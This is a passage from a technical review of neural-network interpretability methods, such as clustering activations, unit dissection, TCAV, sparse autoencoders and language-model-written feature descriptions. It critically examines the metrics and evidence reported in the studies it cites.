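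This merging algorithm stores the distance between every pair of vectors, which takes about 450 gigabytes of memory for 245,000 words. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) replaced it with k-means, which needed 14 gigabytes for 906,000 words. They formed 600 clusters per layer and compared them with existing linguistic tags instead of collecting new human judgements. A cluster is aligned if at least 95 per cent of its words have the same tag, and a tag is covered if at least one cluster aligns with it. Clusters with five or fewer different words don't count. The table gives the results for BERT's top layer.

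| Tags | Algorithm | Words clustered | Clusters aligned (%) | Tags covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Merging | 245,000 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| Part of speech | K-means | 245,000 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Part of speech | K-means | 906,000 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| Grammatical role (CCG) | Merging | 222,000 | 67.2 | 22.6 |
| Grammatical role (CCG) | K-means | 222,000 | 70.5 | 23.6 |
| Grammatical role (CCG) | K-means | 923,000 | 76.8 | 25.9 |
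| Semantic | Merging | 223,000 | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Semantic | K-means | 223,000 | 58.8 | 59.7 |
| Semantic | K-means | 797,000 | 68.0 | 67.2 |

K-means did at least as well as merging on the same data and better with more data. The absolute numbers are weak evidence about ordinary language models, because Hawasly and colleagues had tuned each BERT model to output the tags. They did this so that they could compare the algorithms against something like a right answer. In layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, which had no such tuning, only 27.5 per cent of the clusters aligned with a part of speech, and those clusters covered 25 of the 45 tags.

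When the researchers removed words that occur fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data, Llama's clusters covered only 13 tags. They take this as evidence that the method benefits from more data. But some tags, such as those for determiners and pronouns, consist mainly of a few very common words, which the filter would remove. Removing the same amount of text at random would better test whether the amount of data matters.

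High scores are also easy to get on both measures. A cluster with six adverbs of time is enough to cover the tag "adverb", even if every other adverb is in a mixed cluster. Alignment doesn't require the tag to distinguish a cluster from the others. Even if all 600 clusters aligned perfectly with 45 tags, each tag would fit 13 clusters on average. In a reverse probe, the tags could account for at most 5.5 of the 9.2 bits in the cluster index.

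*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces the clustering algorithm with a codebook that it learns step by step. A small encoder transforms each activation vector, and the method assigns the result to the nearest codebook vector, which then moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. To explain a word in a new text, the method returns the other words that share its code. The language model never uses this codebook, so the codes only describe its activations, as k-means clusters do.

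### Clusters that a language model names

K-means returns K clusters whether or not the activations form groups. Density-based methods identify regions where the activations are concentrated, so they can detect when there is only one group. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) applied one of these methods to ResNet152, a network trained on ImageNet's categories. At layer 34, the activations for the photographs formed a single group. By layer 97 there were two density peaks, one for animals and one for objects, and the peaks for the final categories appeared around layer 140.

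In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) applied density-based clustering to language models. They sampled 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from 5,000 sentences and reduced each layer's vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. HDBSCAN then grouped the tokens in dense regions into clusters and left the rest unassigned. The share of tokens assigned to a cluster fell from about 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in later ones. The median was 45 per cent, so names for the clusters would leave out more than half of the tokens in a typical layer.

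Another language model, Mistral-Small-24B, named the clusters. For each one, it received up to 20 of the most frequent tokens, four snippets of text and the ten most frequent next-token predictions, and returned a label of two to six words. The same model also sorted the clusters into types, using a separate prompt that omitted these labels and the layer's depth. Across all layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it classified 45.7 per cent of 9,398 clusters as being about meaning, 45.1 per cent as about grammar or word form, and most of the rest as about both. For Qwen3-8B, which had 11,496 clusters, the figures were 39.8 and 53.2 per cent. Mixed clusters became more common in later layers.

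Specht and colleagues call the labels "hypotheses for inspection" and don't use them for clustering or for comparing networks. But the percentages depend entirely on the language model's judgement, and the annotation procedure they describe has no human check. When the researchers used cluster membership to match clusters from two stages of a model's training, one of the best matches paired "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". Either the match is poor or a label is wrong, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

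One of their experiments used no labels. They took 5,000 English sentences with Mandarin translations and measured how much the clusters activated by the two sentences in each pair overlapped. The overlap was 0.245 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.196 for randomly paired sentences. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, it was 0.141 for translations and 0.140 for random pairs. Some of Qwen's clusters must therefore respond to something that translations share. This could be meaning, but shared punctuation or sentence structure would also raise the overlap.

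### Following an image from layer to layer

A single cluster index describes an input at one layer. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run k-means at several layers and describe an image by the resulting sequence of cluster indices. If an image is closest to centre 2 at the first chosen layer, centre 5 at the second and centre 1 at the third, its path is 2→5→1.

They tested this on a network that had learned a shortcut. In its training images, most cats had a red patch and most dogs had a blue one. The network classified 96.5 per cent of similar test images correctly, but only 54 per cent when the patch colours were random. Among 10,000 images, one path contained 4,578, of which 4,526 showed dogs and 4,576 had a blue patch. At least 50 of the 52 cats on this path therefore had blue patches, so patch colour describes the path better than the animal does. A third path contained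 847 images with patches of assorted colours, split almost evenly between cats and dogs. The experimenters already knew about the patches, but someone who didn't would have had to notice them by looking through the images on each path.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measure how much of the network's behaviour a path preserves, by training a separate classifier to predict the network's output from the path alone. For a network that recognises five hair colours in portraits, five clusters in the final layer predicted its answer 71 per cent of the time. Adding the earlier layers raised this to 81 per cent, and using 15 clusters in the final layer raised it to about 90 per cent, where it levelled off. Five clusters can fail to match the five possible answers because k-means minimises the variance within clusters without regard to the boundaries the network uses to decide, so it can merge two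 answers and divide a third.

Paths are also less stable than the network's answers. When the researchers shifted portraits by up to 5 per cent and rescaled them by up to 10 per cent, the network still gave the right answer for 92 per cent of them, but only 78 per cent of the cluster indices stayed the same. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network's representation is drifting. It also complicates concept attribution, because a slight shift can change a portrait's index without changing the hair colour. Some of the changes probably come from images close to a boundary between clusters, where a tiny movement changes the index.

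For a large vision transformer, the researchers grouped the representations at four layers into 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters. An image's path is the sequence of clusters it falls into across these layers. Of the 800,000 possible paths, 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47 per cent of the images. To label the clusters, the researchers showed gpt-4o-mini grids of images whose paths differ at only one layer and asked for the visual feature that most clearly distinguishes each group. The answers included "Cool blue hues" and "Warm red-orange tones" at the first layer and "Clear-sky" at the second. The researchers told gpt-4o-mini to avoid category names, so the absence of categories from the labels isn't evidence about the vision transformer.

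### Thirty clusters of eye scans

In *Deep-learning-based clustering of OCT images for biomarker discovery in age-related macular degeneration*, Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024) used clusters to look for signs of disease that doctors had not yet catalogued. They used a version of BYOL to train a network without labels on 46,496 retinal scans, then divided about 7,300 of the scans into 30 clusters with k-means. Two teams, each with a senior and a junior eye specialist, independently described the clusters.

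For each cluster, a team saw ten scans from different patients, with heatmaps of the areas most relevant to the cluster, and proposed up to three common features. The team then saw ten more scans, and a feature counted only if most of these had it. If no feature described the majority, the cluster was "heterogeneous". The teams gave matching descriptions for 27 of the 30 clusters. Of these, 23 concerned the disease. Seven showed signs that existing grading systems use, and 16 showed subtypes or combinations that those systems leave out. The other four concerned image or scan quality, such as off-centre scans.

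Agreement between independent teams is better evidence than one set of labels, but the teams may have had some of the same hints, because the researchers had numbered the clusters from best to worst eyesight and the specialists could look at other clusters with the same disease grade. It is also uncertain whether the new subtypes are medically useful. The clusters predicted patients' current eyesight with an average error of 11.5 letters on a reading chart, compared with 18.4 for the existing grades. They were only slightly better at predicting the time until late-stage disease, with an average error of 0.75 years compared with 0.76. Holland and colleagues present the clusters as proposals for clinicians to refine, which seems right.

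### Labels from maps, specialists and language models

One of the eye-scan clusters corresponded to the existing grade "healthy", so a reverse probe using the existing grades as its concepts would have given it that label. But the specialists saw abnormalities where the retina meets the gel that fills the eye. They were also surprised by a cluster that combined severe tissue loss with a thick choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, because such loss usually goes with a thin one. A probe could have described that cluster only if its concepts already included choroid thickness.

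Specialists are slow, however. At thirty clusters in an hour and a half, one team would need over 1,000 hours to label the roughly 21,000 clusters that Specht and colleagues labelled in Llama and Qwen. A language model can label that many, and it isn't restricted to a list either.

The answers a labeller is allowed to give matter as much as who the labeller is. BERT's annotators could call a cluster uninterpretable, and the eye specialists could call one heterogeneous. The prompts used by Specht and colleagues and by Kroeger and Bindschaedler had no such option, so every cluster got a name, even if its members had nothing in common. A reverse probe would instead score badly on such a cluster.

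The approaches can also be combined. A language model or a specialist could propose names, an expert model could mark which other inputs have the named properties, and a reverse probe could test on held-out inputs whether these properties predict the clusters. This would measure how well plausible names fit the clusters, though the expert model's mistakes would lower the score.

### Codes built into the network

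All the networks above can work without the codes that researchers matched with concepts. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman make codes part of the computation. At a chosen point, the network compares an activation vector a with C stored code vectors and replaces a with the sum of the few most similar ones. The network is then trained with this restriction, so it learns to use the codes.

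A network that picks one code out of 1,000 can distinguish 1,000 states, but picking 8 at once allows more than 10¹⁹ combinations. A network with one index per input needs a separate cluster for red apples, while one that adds codes together could use one code for "red" and another for "apple".

The researchers mostly work with transformers, where each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. They put a codebook on each attention head, which moves information between words, or after the feedforward block, which processes each word separately. The codes replace what that component adds to the total and leave the rest of the total unchanged. A code's label therefore describes only that component's contribution, rather than everything the network has computed so far.

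Researchers can label a code, like a cluster, by reading the text in which it is active, then test the label by activating the code elsewhere. Tamkin and colleagues first did this with a network trained on sequences from a finite state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states. The machine had far more states than the layer had units, yet the network assigned states to distinct codes. When the researchers activated the code for a different state, the network continued as if the machine were in that state. In language models, they activated codes linked to a topic, and the generated text moved towards that topic.

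With k-means clusters, the nearest equivalent is to replace an activation vector with a cluster's centre. The network was not trained to use these centres, so if its output gets worse, the label may be wrong or the replacement may have removed details that the network needs. Built-in codes avoid this ambiguity because the component outputs only codes. However, the results apply to the retrained network, and the original may have organised the same information differently.

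A code built into a network doesn't necessarily correspond to a concept. Many image generators compose a picture from tokens, which are entries in a codebook of visual patterns. One part of the generator predicts a grid of tokens from a prompt or a category, and another turns the grid into an image. The same token for a patch of brown fur could be used in a picture of a dog, a bear or a rug.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, look for the tokens that matter for a given concept. Counting the most common tokens in pictures of dogs isn't enough, because many of them represent grass and sky. Their method, CORTEX, starts with a nonlinear forward probe. They generate images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and train a classifier to recognise the category from each image's 16 by 16 grid of tokens. The best version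 picks the right category 53 per cent of the time and has it among its top five 78 per cent of the time.

They then calculate how strongly the classifier's probability for "dog" responds to small changes in each token's vector, averaged over several noisy copies of the grid. The tokens with the largest effect in each image are candidates, and the candidates that recur most often across images become the explanation of "dog". A second procedure searches the whole codebook, without using existing images, for the combination of tokens that maximizes the classifier's confidence.

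Yang and colleagues check their results by covering the parts of an image that correspond to the selected tokens and measuring how much the confidence of four other image classifiers drops, compared with covering random parts. They report that their selection outperforms the baselines. This is good evidence that the tokens are in the right places, but weaker evidence about what a token represents in the generator, because both the selection and the check rely on classifiers that take finished grids or images as input.

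The researchers also used the method to look for bias. They identified tokens typical of images generated for "white doctor" and "black doctor", then counted them in images generated for "doctor". The "white doctor" tokens appeared 8.55 times per image and the "black doctor" tokens 2.32 times. This ratio of nearly four to one fits the example images, but part of it could come from tokens that are common in many kinds of images, such as those for pale backgrounds. Counting the same tokens in images generated for unrelated prompts would show how large that part is.

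## Which other methods assign concepts to parts of a network?

A reverse probe assigns concepts to clusters of inputs, while most other methods assign them to something inside the network, such as a single unit, a weighted set of units or a direction in activation space.

### Single units

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, tests each unit as a detector that outlines a concept in the image. A unit in a convolutional layer outputs one activation for each position in a grid, so its activations form a coarse map of the image. The procedure is:

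1. Record the unit's activations at every position in every image of a labelled collection, and find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it is above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry each concept's label.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU). If M is the set of marked pixels and L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, both taken over the whole collection, then

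IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

The unit gets the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 30,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. The IoU is 2,000/38,000, or 0.053, so the unit can count as a lamp detector even though four fifths of the pixels it marks aren't part of a lamp.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is too high for concepts that cover a large area, though. IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one, and a unit marks only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. A colour that covers more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels therefore can't reach the threshold, even if every marked pixel has that colour.

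To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, people accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels and 82 per cent of the human ones. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the collection had few labels for the simple patterns those units respond to.

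Labelling units makes sense only if the units are special compared with other directions. The rotation experiment, in which 80 per cent of the matched concepts disappeared, suggests they are. When the researchers rotated the space by smaller amounts, the number of matches fell gradually. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes would be.

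### Logical formulas for units

A single concept may describe a unit poorly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the IoU score but searches for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Its method, Compositional Explanations, uses beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

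They applied it to the last 512 convolutional units of a scene classifier, using 1,105 concepts. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some of that rise is automatic, because the search can always keep the shorter formula if a longer one fits worse. But many of the formulas are clearly better descriptions. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

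Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and found that 69 per cent responded to some meaningful combination. The other 31 per cent were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. It is often impossible to tell from the formula alone which kind a unit is. For example, the images for the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all contain vertical rails, but the formula looks like a random list because the collection has no label for them.

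The method also works on text, where a concept is present or absent in the whole input rather than in a region of it. In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Mu and Andreas found a unit that responds when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. The higher the IoU between a unit and its formula, the less accurate this network was on inputs that activated the unit (r = −0.60), probably because units that a few words can describe follow crude shortcuts. In the scene classifier the correlation was positive (r = 0.31), so a high IoU alone doesn't show whether a unit is doing anything sensible.

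Beam search can miss the best formula. Suppose a unit responds to two image regions, both showing red apples. "Red" and "apple" each label six regions, and the two red apples are the only regions with both labels. "Stem" labels just one of the red apples. The IoU is 1/3 for "red" and for "apple", and 1/2 for "stem". A search that keeps only the best candidate keeps "stem", and adding one concept to it never raises the IoU above 1/2, whereas "red AND apple" scores 1. A beam of ten makes this less likely, but it can still happen when there are over a thousand concepts.

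La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often beam search misses the best formula. With 1,105 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, too many to score one by one. Their algorithm calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula if that is lower than a score it has already found. To calculate this bound, it counts pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, because an AND between two concepts can only keep pixels that have both. When concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from beam search were not the best ones.

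"Best" here means best among formulas that grow by one concept at a time, which leaves out some simple patterns. One is the cluster that mixed red squares with blue circles, on which the linear reverse probe also failed. The last step in building a formula either adds every picture that has some property or removes every picture that has it or lacks it. No last step can produce exactly this cluster, because red squares and blue circles have no property in common and every property also occurs in pictures outside the cluster. The remedy, as for the reverse probe, is to add "red and square" to the list of concepts.

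Network Dissection also uses only the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU for a chosen range of activations, so the same unit can have one formula for its strongest activations and another for moderate ones.

### Labels from CLIP and from generated images

Outlining concepts in thousands of images takes a lot of work. *CoSy* (2024) points out that Network Dissection and Compositional Explanations both need these outlines and mainly suit convolutional units. An external model can draw the outlines, as in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), but concepts can also be assigned without them.

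*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors that it was trained to make similar when the text fits the image. For image i and word j, with CLIP vectors Iᵢ and Tⱼ, the method computes

Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ,

which gives each word a column of numbers, one per image. It then records the unit's average activation on each image, and the unit gets the word whose column is most similar to this list of activations. If a unit responds strongly to images 3, 8 and 20 and weakly to the rest, the method looks for a word that fits images 3, 8 and 20 better than the others.

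It always finds one, even for a unit that responds to nothing in particular. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, try to catch such cases with a method they call SIEVE:

- **Select.** They keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times its median, and take the 20 images that activate it most.
- **Hypothesize.** They crop each image to the most active region, cluster the crops, and use CLIP to pick two phrases for each cluster. A unit can therefore get several labels.
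- **Verify.** They give each phrase to an image generator and run the new images through the network.

The test score is the activation rate. If T is the threshold that the unit exceeds on 1 per cent of ordinary images, then

activation rate = share of generated images with activation above T.

For one unit in a ResNet-18, the candidate labels were "curly dense coat" and a phrase about small round whiskers. The activation rate was 0.98 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the whiskers label is probably wrong.

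In the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect and 45.0 per cent for Network Dissection. This comparison overstates the improvement in the labels, because Ji and colleagues compute the mean over all their labels, discard every label below it, and report the mean of the rest, which would raise any method's score. Without this Verify step, SIEVE reached 72.9 per cent, so nearly half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from discarding labels. SIEVE also benefited from leaving out units without a distinct response.

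The correct labels are known only for the final layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category. SIEVE's labels for this layer had an average similarity of 0.791 to the correct names, compared with 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect's when both used the same list of words. SIEVE is mainly better at identifying units that should be left unlabelled, which is still useful.

A high activation rate shows that pictures of curly coats activate the unit, but not that the unit is specific to curly coats, since a unit that responds to every dog would also score highly. The test also needs an image generator that can produce the kind of images the network was trained on. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's mean activation rate fell to 75.5 per cent, and Ji and colleagues show that the generated images differ from real ones in perspective and texture.

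### Combinations of units and directions

A concept may depend on many units, none of which is a good detector by itself. In Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, a concept gets a weight for each unit in a layer. At each position p of the grid, the method adds up the weighted activations,

m(p) = w₁a₁(p) + w₂a₂(p) + … + w_N a_N(p),

and fits the weights so that m is high inside the regions labelled with the concept and low elsewhere. This is a forward probe that runs at every position, so it needs the same outlines as Network Dissection.

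The weights give some idea of which units carry the concept, though the weight can be split in many ways among units that respond alike, just as it can between "apple" and "fruit" in a reverse probe. A second version allows only a few non-zero weights. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses this version with 16 units, the number that Fong and Vedaldi recommend for objects.

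TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) tests whether a concept affects a network's output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that scores photographs for "doctor". TCAV can test whether the concept "woman" affects that score, even though nobody mentioned the concept in training.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method, defines a concept by examples. You collect some images that show the concept and some random ones, record their activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights form a vector v with one entry per activation in the layer. This vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side.

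If a is an image's activation vector at that layer and h(a) is the class score that the later layers compute from it, the sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(a) · v,

which is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a little way along v. Suppose the layer has two units, the score is 3a₁ − 2a₂, and v is (0.8, 0.6). Then S = 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so a small step towards the concept raises the score. The published summary for a class is the share of its images for which S is positive. It ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that barely changes the score of every image gets the same 100 per cent as one that dominates it.

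TCAV needs only examples of the concept, not the outlines that Net2Vec requires. However, it works only if a linear classifier can detect the concept. In the plane where the two red clusters sit at opposite corners, the best linear classifier for "red" has weights of zero, so TCAV has no direction to test.

### Groups found without labels

In all these methods somebody chooses the concepts in advance. Other methods find groups or directions first and name them afterwards.

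ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) takes images from one class, cuts them into segments of similar colour and texture, and runs k-means on the segments' activations at one layer. For police vans, one cluster might contain pieces of tyre and another pieces of lettering. ACE then ranks the clusters with TCAV's derivative. Reverse probing also uses k-means, but it puts each whole photograph in one cluster. Because ACE clusters segments, it can separate an apple from the table beneath it. ACE doesn't name the clusters, so a person has to look at them.

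K-means allows each segment to belong to only one cluster. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) replaces it with non-negative matrix factorisation. Put the activations of a class's images into a table A, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each of the layer's d units. The method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

A ≈ A′V.

Each of the d′ rows of V is a direction in activation space, and each row of A′ gives the amount of every direction at one position. If every row of A′ had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, this would be clustering, with the rows of V as the centres. The entries can take other values, so a position can contain some of the direction for "red" and some of the direction for "apple".

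Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas describe testing the factorisation by passing A′V to the later layers in place of A and checking how much accuracy the network loses. A small loss shows that the directions together preserve the information needed for accurate predictions, but it doesn't show that any one direction has the right name.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Colin and colleagues used to find features, goes further in the same direction. With d₁, …, d_m as its list of directions, usually many more than there are units, it approximates an activation vector as

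a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where nearly all the z's are zero for any one input. Each direction, together with its z, is called a feature. The hope is that polysemantic units mix several concepts because there are more concepts than units, and that a longer list gives each concept its own entry.

There can be many thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models name them. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this practice to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023 on the 307,200 units in the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a unit and wrote a description of the unit. A language model then used only that description to predict the unit's activation on each word of other passages. The correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.8 or more for only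 about 1,000 units, or 0.3 per cent. A low correlation may mean that the description is wrong, that no short description exists, or that the predicting model isn't good at the task.

Feldhus and Kopf sort the tests of such descriptions into five kinds. Researchers check whether the description predicts the feature's activations, whether inputs that fit the description activate the feature, whether changing the feature affects the output as the description implies, how similar the description is to a known answer, and how people judge it. Feldhus and Kopf consider the output tests the most rigorous, but most automatic tests still measure only correlation.

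Another method labels attention heads using their weights instead of activations. The weights are enough to calculate which word a head tends to turn into which other word. If it turns "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo", the head can be labelled "country to capital".

### Features with several meanings

Sparse autoencoders haven't removed the problem of mixed meanings. Feldhus and Kopf call them "not a silver bullet" and note results in which they did worse than linear probes. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can give a unit or feature more than one description. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of a feature's activations, uses a separate language model to turn each passage into a vector, and groups the vectors into five clusters with k-means. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then describes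 each cluster from the 20 passages in it that activate the feature most strongly.

Clustering here serves the opposite purpose from clustering in reverse probing. K-means divides the inputs that activate one unit according to another model's representation of their meaning, so the clusters don't show how the original network groups those inputs.

PRISM measures how mixed a feature is by the average similarity between its five descriptions. It gave descriptions as different as "quantities", "articles" and "opinions" to one unit in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. In a small study, seven people rated how coherent the descriptions were for each of eight features, and their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's scores.

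To test a description of a feature, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit the description, then compared how strongly the feature activated on those texts and on 1,000 random ones. The score, called AUC, is the share of pairs of one fitting and one random text in which the fitting text activates the feature more, so 0.5 is chance.

| Units or features | Rival method (one description) | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
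|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL units | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B units | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope autoencoder features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but the best of five descriptions will naturally tend to score higher than a single one. With only ten texts per description, the best of five meaningless descriptions would score about 0.61 on average. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is far above that, so at least one of the five descriptions is usually good. On average, though, PRISM's descriptions are no better than the single descriptions they are compared with.

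The researchers conclude that units are easier to describe than autoencoder features. I would be cautious about that.

The published formula counts a tie as a failure. An autoencoder feature is often exactly zero on both texts, and these ties would push its score below 0.5 even if the description were harmless. Something like this seems to have produced the 0.43 in the table.

The quality of a description also depends on which inputs the describing model is shown. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 named autoencoder features of image networks from sets of images, then used each name to identify which of up to 200 held-out images showed the concept. For satellite images and tissue slides, the images that activated a feature most strongly were poor examples of its concept. A feature for pale staining, for instance, may respond most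 strongly to an empty slide. Drawing images from a wider range of activations raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65.0 to 71.2 per cent for satellite images and from 63.6 to 69.9 per cent for tissue.

A model that answered "yes" to every image would have an F1 of 67 per cent, not the 50 per cent that Meissen and colleagues treat as chance. Its precision would be only 50 per cent, so precision is more informative here. With random images as counterexamples, precision was between 70 and 72 per cent on all three collections, so the names carry information but are far from exact.

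### The methods compared

| Method | What gets the label | Annotation needed | Combinations | Tested on the network's output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | One unit | Outlined regions | No | No |
| Compositional Explanations | One unit | Outlined regions, or labels for whole texts | Concepts, through AND, OR and NOT | Yes, in a separate experiment |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | One unit | A list of words | No | No |
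| SIEVE | One unit, with several labels if needed | A list of words | No | For a few units; the main test is on activations |
| Net2Vec | A weighted set of units | Outlined regions | Units | No |
| TCAV | A direction | Example images | Units | Yes, through the derivative |
| ACE | A cluster of image segments | None, but a person names it | No | Yes, through TCAV |
| ICE | A direction | None, but a person names it | Units; several directions per position | Yes, for all directions together |
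| Autoencoder features | A direction | None; a language model names it | Units; several features per input | In some studies |
| PRISM | A unit or feature, with five descriptions | None; a language model names it | No | No |
| Reverse probing | A region of activation space | A list of the concepts in each image | Concepts, through a linear map | No |

Net2Vec combines units to find one concept, while Compositional Explanations and reverse probing combine concepts to describe one part of the network. A method can do either without the other. For example, Net2Vec doesn't combine concepts, so to find red apples rather than apples in general, it would need a separate set of weights and enough outlined examples of red apples.

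### Does reverse probing label any part of the network?

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas argue that forward and reverse linear probes are limited in how far they interpret a network because neither assigns an understandable concept to its internal units. They criticize TCAV, ACE and ICE on similar grounds. They say Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations and Net2Vec do link concepts to units, but need images with the concepts outlined, which are expensive to produce.

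Their distinction between Net2Vec and TCAV is hard to defend, since both fit a linear classifier to a layer's activations and produce a list of weights. The objection is correct about reverse probing, because its weights connect concepts with cluster indices, not units.

Laina and colleagues set out to measure whether a representation as a whole groups images in a way that makes sense to people, not to label units. Their method labels regions of the layer's activation space, each made up of the points closer to one cluster's centre than to any other.

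Labelling a region makes sense when a concept depends on many units. Suppose half the photographs in a set show red apples, which raise the activation of 400 units by half a standard deviation each, and the units otherwise vary independently. Guessing from any one unit whether a photograph shows a red apple would be right only 60 per cent of the time, so a method that labels units would probably find nothing. Across all 400 units, the photographs with and without red apples are 10 standard deviations apart, and assigning each photograph to the group with the nearer centre would almost never be wrong.

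The objection still matters to anyone who wants to find the concept inside the network, for example in order to remove it. A cluster label doesn't say which 400 units to look at. The centres contain some of this information, though. For an activation vector a and two clusters with centres μⱼ and μₖ,

‖a − μⱼ‖² − ‖a − μₖ‖² = 2(μₖ − μⱼ) · a + constant,

so the units in which the two centres differ most have the largest weights in deciding between the clusters. Applied to the two clusters of French horns, this would produce a list of units that separate horns with players from horns without. It wouldn't show that those units represent people, because the two sets of photographs probably differ in other ways too. And in the red-apple example, the list would have 400 equal entries, with no unit that deserves the label more than the others.

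## Can the score be high or low for reasons outside the network?

A reverse-probing score can change even when the network stays the same, because it also depends on the list of concepts, the expert models that label the photographs with them, the number of clusters and the collection of photographs. A high score may also have little to do with training, since an untrained network, or even the raw pixels, might score well too.

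### Missing and correlated concepts

Suppose a network sorts photographs of 500 kinds of object into 1,000 equal clusters, two for each kind, with one for objects facing left and one for objects facing right. Every cluster is easy to describe in words. But if the list of concepts includes the objects but not the directions, the probe recovers only 8.97 of the 9.97 bits, because the missing property carries 1 bit. Its accuracy is only 50 per cent, because it can't distinguish the two clusters for each object, while its NMI is 0.95. If the clusters were organised only by direction, every score would be close to zero, and the clusters would look meaningless.

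A listed concept can also score well because an unlisted one occurs in the same images. In Kroeger and Bindschaedler's test with red patches on cats and blue ones on dogs, nearly every image on one path showed a dog with a blue patch. A reverse probe with "cat" and "dog" on its list but no patch colours would describe this path as "dog" and score almost as well. Refitting with some concepts removed, as the encoding probe does, controls only for concepts on the list. A better check is to find images that have only one of the two properties, such as dogs with red patches, and see which cluster they fall into.

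Listed concepts can also substitute for each other. With only ImageNet's human-assigned categories, the probe for OBoW had an NMI of 64.73. In a separate test, Laina and colleagues used only the other concepts, nearly all of them from expert models, and the NMI was 64.82. With everything on the list, it was 71.50. Either group alone accounts for most of the score, so whichever one a researcher enters first will seem to matter most.

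### Mistakes that the experts share with the network

Laina and colleagues assert that the noise in the experts' labels is small compared with the noise in the relationship between concepts and representations. They give no figures for this, and they concede that the sentiment labels are unreliable.

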